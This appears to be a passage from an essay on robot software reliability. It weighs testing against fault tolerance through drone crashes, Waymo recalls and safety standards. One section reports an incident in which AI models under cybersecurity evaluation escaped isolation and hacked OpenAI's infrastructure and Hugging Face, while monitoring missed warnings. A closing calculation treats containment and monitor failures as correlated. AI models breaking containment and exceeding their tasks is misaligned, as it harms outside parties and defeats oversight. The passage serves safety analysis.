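Developers report far more use of simulation than the GitHub projects suggest. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers and found that 85 percent had used simulation for testing. Of these, 60 percent had also used it in automated tests, which is about half of all respondents. The researchers recruited through ROS and Reddit communities, where simulator users may have been more willing to respond. The figures also include anyone who had used simulation even once, however long ago.

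The service robot developers interviewed and surveyed for *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020) concentrated on implementation and real-world testing, which they often preferred to simulation. They ranked robustness and validation as their most pressing challenges, and typically responded with thorough testing. But if most of the testing comes late and on the complete robot, it is harder to tell whether a failure came from the controller, its integration or something else.

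Research also favours testing the complete robot over testing its parts. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and assigned 43 to simulation and 13 to real-world tests, but only seven to integration tests and three to unit tests. Katz and colleagues showed with a rover's navigation software that tests of a single module can expose faults that tests of the whole robot would hardly ever trigger. The review and the GitHub study share some authors, so their agreement that robot testing is often ad hoc is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

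Formal methods are rarer still. The researchers found no model checking in the 141 GitHub projects. If those projects were a random sample, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 2 percent of such projects use it. The researchers suggest that the tools are weak or hard to fit into a robot developer's normal work. They also say that control engineers often know little about software testing, and that software engineers often know little about control theory.

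*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes how ANYbotics, which makes four-legged industrial robots, piloted a simulation testing method and then deployed it. The pilot covered five obstacle layouts, including boxes, cylinders and an L-shaped corridor. Eight engineers, most with over three years of professional experience, then assessed the method in a survey. This shows that a robot maker can build systematic simulation into its work, but a company that invites researchers to improve its testing is unlikely to be typical.

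### Two drones in the rain

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) summarises documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. One drone cut power to its six propellers at 66 metres and fell, and four minutes later the other did the same at 56 metres. Their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground, after a software update made the sensors more sensitive to rain. The NTSB's probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

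Fault removal was weak here, because the update made the drone perform worse in rain. The standard way to catch such a regression is to repeat a set of rain tests with every new version.

Fault tolerance was weak too. The earlier MK27 had switches that closed when it touched the ground. According to Futurism's *Droning On*, a source told Bloomberg that the MK27's software confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no such switches, possibly because it drops parcels from about four metres up instead of landing in the customer's yard. The two-of-three rule would have kept the motors running unless rain had affected two sensors at once.

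A reasonableness check might also have helped, without adding weight. Even in free fall, a drone takes 3.7 seconds to drop 66 metres, so an altitude reading that falls from 66 metres to zero faster than that is certainly wrong. However, this check would catch only a sudden jump, not a slow downward drift.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing in March 2025. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 drones crashed* (2025) said the company had used multiple sensor inputs to exclude the problem, but declined to explain what it had done about the lidar. If Amazon did use multiple inputs this way, its remedy for a fault that testing had missed was partly fault tolerance.

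Both drones were on experimental flights and the crashes injured nobody, so one could also argue that the tests served their purpose. This argument fits another MK30 crash even better. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon was testing a contingency landing on 21 February 2025. The team put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected that drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

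The team had deliberately combined two hazards, and found a failure that a test with either one alone might not have produced. It also found that the contingency procedure could end in a loss of control. Lussier and colleagues wanted more tests like this, though these tests did not catch everything. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* lists later incidents in which two MK30s hit a crane and another clipped an internet cable.

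### A robotaxi that left the school bus too early

Companies rarely publish the bugs that reach their users, but US vehicle makers must report safety defects to NHTSA. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces one bug to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a function to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. In combination with the existing function, the change could cause the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive off while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

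The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers noticed such events becoming more frequent and identified the cause in October. The last of 3,067 cars received the repair on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

As with the drones, an update broke something that had worked. A regression test that included a school bus might still have missed the fault, because the cars did slow down or stop, and an oracle that checked only for this would have passed the release. The oracle also needed to check that the car stayed stopped until the bus switched off its lights.

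The repair may have been incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. These accounts could both be true if the update removed one fault but left others that produced the same behaviour, and later updates dealt with those.

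### Repeated wrong turns into roadworks

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows more clearly how a failure can persist after a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and two Straits Times articles, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, cover the later ones.

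| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs that closed the ramp | temporary limits on freeway driving, better handling of known closures |
| 18 May | seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | new limits on freeway driving, recall of 3,871 cars, software update from 16 June |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways | |
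| 5 November | three cars enter a construction zone near Burlingame, California | California bans Waymo from its freeways, Waymo stops freeway driving elsewhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for closed freeway lanes | remedy still in development |

Waymo names two possible causes for the events in May. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in the decisional mechanism and the second a fault in perception, so repairing one would leave the other in place. The June update addressed both and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. These changes added fault tolerance as well as removing faults, but three cars still drove into a construction zone 19 weeks later.

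Whether Waymo had tested enough depends on the standard. Its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway construction zones. But the testing fell short when judged by the hazard, because roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, road workers have little protection, and Waymo had known about the problem since April. The California Department of Motor Vehicles applied a similar standard when it called the cars an "imminent hazard". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. The ban also covers driverless tests on the state's freeways, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation, closed tracks or other states.

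Other recalls concern equally foreseeable situations. NHTSA describes a fault in 3,791 Waymo vehicles that could make them slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo filed another recall after a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and collided when something briefly hid the officer. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke could confuse the cars, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. Most people would expect a driver to cope with floods, smoke, roadworks and police officers. Developers seem to have less trouble thinking of these hazards than covering enough variants of each.

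### A test that reached another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Training, isolation and monitoring should each have helped prevent this.

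Training serves as fault prevention here, and should produce a model that keeps to its assigned task even when it could get further by breaking rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the models' actions were misaligned with their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The fault was therefore already active before the evaluation, and the models ran under reduced safeguards, so safety depended more on isolation.

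Isolation is a form of fault tolerance because it limits how far the effects of an error can spread. But an isolated test environment is also software with development faults, and the models exploited vulnerabilities in infrastructure that the environments shared. Unlike a natural hazard such as rain on a lidar, a model with hacking skills can search for weaknesses. It may therefore trigger within days a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in ten years, so a long record without incidents is weak evidence that the isolation will hold.

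Monitoring should have detected the errors in time for somebody to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had a suitable detector but wasn't using it in one of the places where it was most needed. The company also checked the detector itself, afterwards and on a single known incident, so the result doesn't show how many other incidents it would catch.

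OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but their scope was limited to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks in which the behaviour emerged and the warnings went unheeded.

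OpenAI plans to use both fault avoidance and fault tolerance. It wants to improve alignment during training, regularly run automated tests of its infrastructure for security faults, confine running models behind several layers of protection, and monitor the models' written reasoning. The layers matter because even an evaluation, which is meant to remove or forecast faults, can cause harm outside the test. This one harmed an outside company, whereas the drone that broke when Amazon's contingency test went wrong stayed at the test site.

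### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators examine systems that failed, so their reports can't show how common poor testing is. Suppose 80 of 100 teams test thoroughly and each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident per year, while the other 20 test badly and each have a 20 percent chance. On average, the teams that test thoroughly would have a total of 0.8 serious accidents a year, and the teams that test badly would have 4. Bad testing would then appear in 83 percent of the accident reports, although only 20 percent of the teams test badly.

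Recall records are also biased, because a company can report only the faults it notices. Waymo owns all the cars in its recalls and monitors them in service, so it could spot a rise in school bus violations within weeks. A company that sells its robots may never hear of a similar bug, and a parcel robot that blocks a pavement usually leaves no public record. A long list of recalls can therefore reflect careful monitoring as well as faulty software.

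There is also evidence that the companies with the most recalls practice fault avoidance intensively. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo enters a new city in steps, first with trials on closed courses and then with phased tests on public roads. This matches the staged testing that experts at other companies described to Song and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

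A fair estimate would need test records from a random sample of companies, including those whose systems never made the news. The GitHub study at least avoids the bias of accident reports, because it selected projects without regard to whether anything had gone wrong. It provides the strongest support for the 2005 claim, but only for open-source controllers, whose developers may never have intended them for use on busy streets.

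## Why developers favour fault avoidance

Lussier and colleagues reported in 2005 that developers favour fault avoidance, but discussed the reasons only briefly. There is good evidence that fault tolerance is often expensive, hard to build and hard to evaluate. The claim that developers neglect it for these reasons is mostly inference, because surveys of robot developers have covered their methods and problems, not why they prefer one means to another.

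### What a simple calculation suggests

Suppose a fault in the parcel robot becomes active once every 100 hours on average, and every activation causes a failure unless something prevents it. If all the faults are equally active and the developers remove half of them, the robot fails every 200 hours on average. If they instead add a mechanism with 90 percent coverage, one activation in ten causes a failure, so the robot fails every 1,000 hours. To match this by removal alone, they would have to remove nine out of ten faults.

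Using both testing and the mechanism should give one failure every 2,000 hours, but only if the mechanism handles the faults that testing missed as well as it handles others. Often it won't, because testing tends to catch faults that are also easy to detect in operation, such as crashes, which a watchdog can detect, and to miss faults that are hard to catch either way, such as a slightly wrong map.

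Now suppose easy and hard faults each cause half of the activations. The mechanism catches all the easy ones and 80 percent of the hard ones, so its average coverage is still 90 percent. Testing removes all the easy faults and none of the hard ones.

| Measures taken | Hours between failures if coverage is 90% for all faults | Hours between failures if coverage is 100% for easy and 80% for hard faults |
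|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 |
| testing | 200 | 200 |
| mechanism | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| both | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In the last column, the mechanism makes the tested robot five times as reliable instead of ten. With more thorough testing, this gain can disappear. If easy faults cause 90 percent of activations, testing removes them all, and the mechanism catches only easy faults, then the robot fails every 1,000 hours with or without the mechanism. Developers who had measured its coverage before testing would have expected the robot to fail every 10,000 hours with the mechanism.

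The mechanism can also cause failures, for instance through false alarms. If it caused a failure every 250 hours, the robot in the first example would fail every 200 hours, no better than after removing half the faults. Tolerance is therefore the better option if the mechanism is reliable and covers the faults that remain after testing, but developers seldom know how reliable it is or how many of those faults it covers.

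### Someone to press stop

A research robot usually has a person nearby who can stop or restart it. That person already provides a form of fault tolerance, so an automatic mechanism adds little. In the field missions that Crestani and Godary-Dejean summarise, control systems often failed and left robots unresponsive or out of control, and the remedy was a reboot. In a laboratory, a reboot takes a few minutes. Developers may therefore have seen little need for automatic fault tolerance, but there is no direct evidence for this.

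If the explanation is right, developers should add more fault tolerance when nobody is there to help. The United Nations' new rules for automated driving follow this logic. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish between systems that can ask a user to take over and systems that must manage without one. If the user doesn't respond, even a car with the first kind of system must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", roughly a safe state.

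A person nearby can replace automatic fault tolerance only if stopping the machine ends the danger. That is true of a slow robot in a laboratory but not of a drone above a street. Airliners carry a great deal of redundant equipment even though they have two pilots, because the pilots can't stop in mid-air.

### Paying once or paying for every robot

Redundant equipment adds cost, weight and power consumption to every unit, while developers pay only once to remove a software fault. Suppose a company could prevent the same failures either by adding a $500 sensor to each robot or by spending $20,000 to find and fix a bug. The sensors would be cheaper for ten robots, at $5,000, but would cost $2.5 million for 5,000 robots.

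These costs are real, but they don't explain the pattern that Lussier and colleagues found. If the cost per unit were the main obstacle, developers would tolerate software faults more often than hardware faults, because they can copy a range check or a watchdog to every robot for almost nothing, apart from some computing time. The survey found the opposite. The main expense of a second planner is development, which a small research team might well find too expensive. The cost estimates for diverse software that Powell and colleagues cite concern this kind of work.

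Developers also have to keep spending on removal, because each software update requires new tests. Tolerance needs maintenance too. LAAS-CNRS's *Adaptive fault tolerance* explains that every mechanism depends on assumptions about the likely faults and the application, which developers have to reconsider after a change. For example, a program might run on two computers so that comparing their outputs reveals a hardware fault. If an update makes the program use random numbers, the outputs may differ even when both computers work.

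LAAS has tried to make such changes easier by building fault tolerance mechanisms from small parts that developers can replace while the system runs. The researchers got this to work on ROS but were not entirely satisfied, because ROS offered no way to change the links between nodes at runtime.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

A detector needs a definition of wrong behaviour, which is easy to give for a wheel's speed but hard for a plan or the content of a camera image. The best evidence that this difficulty holds back fault tolerance comes from a planning experiment at LAAS. The researchers were almost certainly interested in the subject, but they left out the plan analyser because they considered it a research problem in itself.

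Even a simple sensor can fail in a way its designers didn't expect. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, describes a Boeing 777 that suddenly pitched upwards after leaving Perth in 2005. An accelerometer had failed. The aircraft had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed accelerometer would always output zero volts. This one output a high voltage, which the computer did not handle correctly.

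Testers have the same difficulty, because a test oracle also needs a definition of wrong behaviour, but they have more time and better information. In a simulator, the oracle can use the pedestrian's true position. The Remote Agent team could spend two minutes checking each plan. A detector on the street may have a fraction of a second and must rely on sensors that could be wrong. The detector's disadvantage is smallest for plans, which a robot can check before it starts to move, so the difficulty of defining errors is a better excuse for weak checks on perception than for weak checks on planning.

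### Mechanisms with faults of their own

Redundant equipment needs additional parts that detect a failure and switch to the backup. Downer cites several researchers who argue that this extra complexity can become the main source of unreliability. Developers can't solve the problem by duplicating the switch, because they would then need another mechanism to manage the two switches, so some part of the system has to work without a backup.

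Spare parts can also introduce new dangers. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The engines fail independently. His numbers give these results:

| | Two engines | Four engines |
|---|---|---|
| At least one explosion | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 1.99% | 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.94% |
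| All engines fail without an explosion | 0.09² = 0.81% | 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.01% |
| Aircraft lost | 2.8% | 3.9% |

Two more engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they nearly double the risk of an explosion. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that the 777 was safer with two engines.

Downer's examples from real aircraft show that redundancy can cause harm, but not how often. He selected accidents and near misses, and an uneventful flight on a backup system attracts little attention. Repairs can also cause harm. This objection is strongest against complicated mechanisms that control a lot of equipment. It is weaker against a safety bag with twenty short rules, which adds little code compared with the planner above it.

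### A benefit that is hard to show

Managers may spend more on testing than on fault tolerance because its results are easier to see, though this too is inference. A tester who has found 50 bugs can list them, while a tolerance mechanism may do nothing visible for a year, until a fault gets past the tests, and even then its success may go unnoticed.

The shortage of data on tolerance is better established. Powell and colleagues regard field data as the most significant evidence about design-fault tolerance, but found few studies that use it, because the relevant failures are rare and the data takes years to collect. Mathematical models need figures that field data often can't supply. Experiments with professional programmers have involved very few versions of a program, and experiments with many versions have mostly used small programs written by students.

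According to Powell and colleagues, the published studies consistently show that the benefit of fault tolerance depends on how independent the versions are and how well the checker works. But researchers present this finding optimistically or pessimistically, depending on whether they want to show the strengths of tolerance or its limits. A developer who read only a few of the papers could get either impression.

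Missing data can't fully explain the preference for fault avoidance, because it also makes the value of another month of testing hard to estimate. Testing has the advantage of producing a bug count that looks like a measure of success, even though the count is weak evidence of how many bugs remain or how much harm those found would have done.

### What the standards require

Standards could contribute to the preference for fault avoidance if they gave companies more credit for documented tests and procedures than for fault tolerance. Several sets of rules are especially relevant to driverless cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera can't recognise a pedestrian in poor light. UL 4600 covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that an autonomous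 product is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

The fifth set is the UN's first global regulation of fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that it was adopted in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation's two parallel texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

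Sorted by the four means, the main requirements and recommendations look like this:

| Rules | Prevention | Removal | Tolerance | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | safety requirements, design and coding rules | reviews and tests, including fault injection | error detection, a safe state reached in time | hazard analysis, numerical targets for hardware |
| ISO 21448 | better sensors or algorithms, limits on use | tests in known scenarios, search for unknown ones | warnings, handover or fallback | estimate of remaining risk, monitoring after release |
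| UL 4600 | hazards addressed in the design, sound development process | evidence from analysis, simulation and road tests | argument for redundancy and degraded operation | safety indicators measured in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | requirements for training data and design | tests of the trained component | monitors, redundancy or other safeguards around it | safety analysis, monitoring in service |
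| UN rules | audited safety management | virtual, track and road tests | safe response to failures, mitigated risk condition | monitoring and reporting of safety events |

All five standards cover all four means, so a company can't satisfy them with avoidance alone. But ISO 26262 treats hardware and software differently. For hardware with the highest safety level, it sets a target of 99 percent for the share of the failure rate that is either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. It sets no comparable target for software, where it mainly grades development and test methods by how strongly it recommends them, although these methods include range checks and other error detection. This resembles the 2005 finding that developers tolerate hardware faults and try to avoid software faults. ISO 26262 can't have caused that finding, because it first appeared in 2011. Most of the research robots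 in the survey wouldn't have needed certification under the older standards either.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that the UN rules require a safety case rather than fixed test procedures. Manufacturers must use it to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities audit whether the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, adds that the system must respond appropriately to failures as well as to normal and critical traffic situations.

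NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives some support to the idea that regulators reward documented process. It lists six groups of provisions in the draft regulation, four of which concern how the manufacturer manages safety, tests the system, argues that it is safe and monitors the cars. Fault tolerance has no group of its own and falls under the requirements for driving. This count is weak evidence, however, because a single line about safe fallback may require more engineering than a chapter about management.

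The reporting rules also had a gap that could make fault tolerance look better than it is. *ADS* (2026), a proposal by the engineering association SAE to revise the rules, pointed out that manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when necessary, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a successful recovery.

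### Why aircraft and robotaxis have so much redundancy

Airbus flight controls use differently designed programs and spare computers, which shows that developers will pay for fault tolerance under the right conditions. An airliner has no safe state in flight, and it costs so much that a spare computer adds little to its price. Errors are also fairly easy to define, because two programs that calculate the angle of a control surface, unlike two planners, should nearly agree.

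Aviation regulators demand failure rates so low that no test could demonstrate them. Downer argues that redundancy is attractive partly because it lets engineers calculate failure rates they can't measure, by multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate units on the assumption that the units fail independently. The lack of failure data therefore encourages fault tolerance in aviation, though it may discourage tolerance in robotics.

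The assumption that components fail independently can be badly wrong. The industry once considered the loss of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the ash.

Robotaxis share some of these conditions. Nobody sits at the wheel, and stopping is safe only in certain places. Waymo therefore gives its cars backup braking, steering and power, and a second computer that can bring the car to a stop. A car that carries paying passengers all day can earn back the cost of backup equipment more easily than a household robot.

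But the spare brakes and computer didn't help with the problems around school buses and closed freeway lanes, where Waymo relied mainly on software updates and driving limits. Robotaxis are thus a clear counterexample to the dominance of fault avoidance in hardware, but much less so in decision-making, where the 2005 survey had found the least fault tolerance.

### The best case for avoidance

Once developers have removed a fault, it can't hurt anyone, and the robot needs no detector for it, no safe place to stop and no operator to deal with false alarms. A tolerance mechanism usually acts only after an error has occurred, when something may already be lost, as in the LAAS experiment with two planners.

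Fault tolerance also depends on fault avoidance, because developers have to write a correct checker. A team that can't write a correct planner has little reason to expect it can write a correct backup and a correct program to choose between them.

There is also a good argument for doing fault avoidance first. When a robot crashes every day, its faults are easy to find, and each hour of testing finds several. A robustness mechanism added at this stage would mostly catch faults that testing is about to remove, as in the last column of the calculation. Simple systems are also easier to test. Downer cites Mary Kaldor's view that Soviet technology was often more reliable than its Western equivalent because it did only what was necessary.

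Careful design, thorough testing and an emergency stop may well be enough for a slow robot that can stop anywhere and whose worst likely failure is a late parcel. The argument for relying on these measures weakens as the consequences of failure grow and the remaining faults get harder to find.

### The best case for using all four means

Powell and colleagues consider a system with no faults a laudable aim, but they argue that developers of complex systems can seldom be confident enough of having achieved it when a failure would kill people or lose enormous sums of money. Even if a program has no faults, nobody can show that it has none. They therefore recommend that developers of highly critical systems assume some faults remain and prepare for them.

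Developers also use components that they can neither verify nor repair. Powell and colleagues describe a planned laptop for aircraft maintenance that would communicate directly with the aircraft. Its commercial operating system would be too complex to be free of security faults, and an attacker could exploit one to interfere with critical equipment. They propose running the same maintenance program on several different operating systems at once. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, gives each copy of the maintenance program the same input and compares the results before anything leaves the laptop.

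This kind of diversity is fairly cheap, since it requires neither a second laptop nor a second version of the maintenance program. It doesn't protect against faults in the hypervisor or in the maintenance program, since every copy of the program has the same faults. The developers still have to prevent or remove these faults, but the hypervisor and the maintenance program are both much more manageable than a whole operating system.

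The four means also inform one another. A hazard analysis shows which faults are worth tolerating. Fault injection tests whether a tolerance mechanism works, and if developers inject faults like the ones their tests missed, they learn how much more reliable the mechanism would make the tested robot, if at all. A log of recoveries then helps them find faults they can remove. A team that relies on avoidance alone gets much of this information only when the robot fails.

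In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases for AI systems should cover training, containment and monitoring. The proposal combines fault prevention with fault tolerance, and monitoring records can also support forecasting. All three had fallen short in the Hugging Face incident two months earlier, so it makes sense to ask for evidence about each.

A safety case also needs evidence about how the model, its containment and its monitoring work together. Suppose a model tries to break out in one task in 1,000, containment fails in one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one breakout in ten. If these failures are independent, an undetected breakout happens once in a million tasks. But a model skilled enough to defeat the containment may also be better at avoiding the monitor. If monitoring misses half of the successful breakouts, an undetected breakout happens once in 200,000 tasks.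 Developers would therefore have to test the monitor on attempts that get past the containment, because its average performance on all attempts could overstate how well it catches breakouts.
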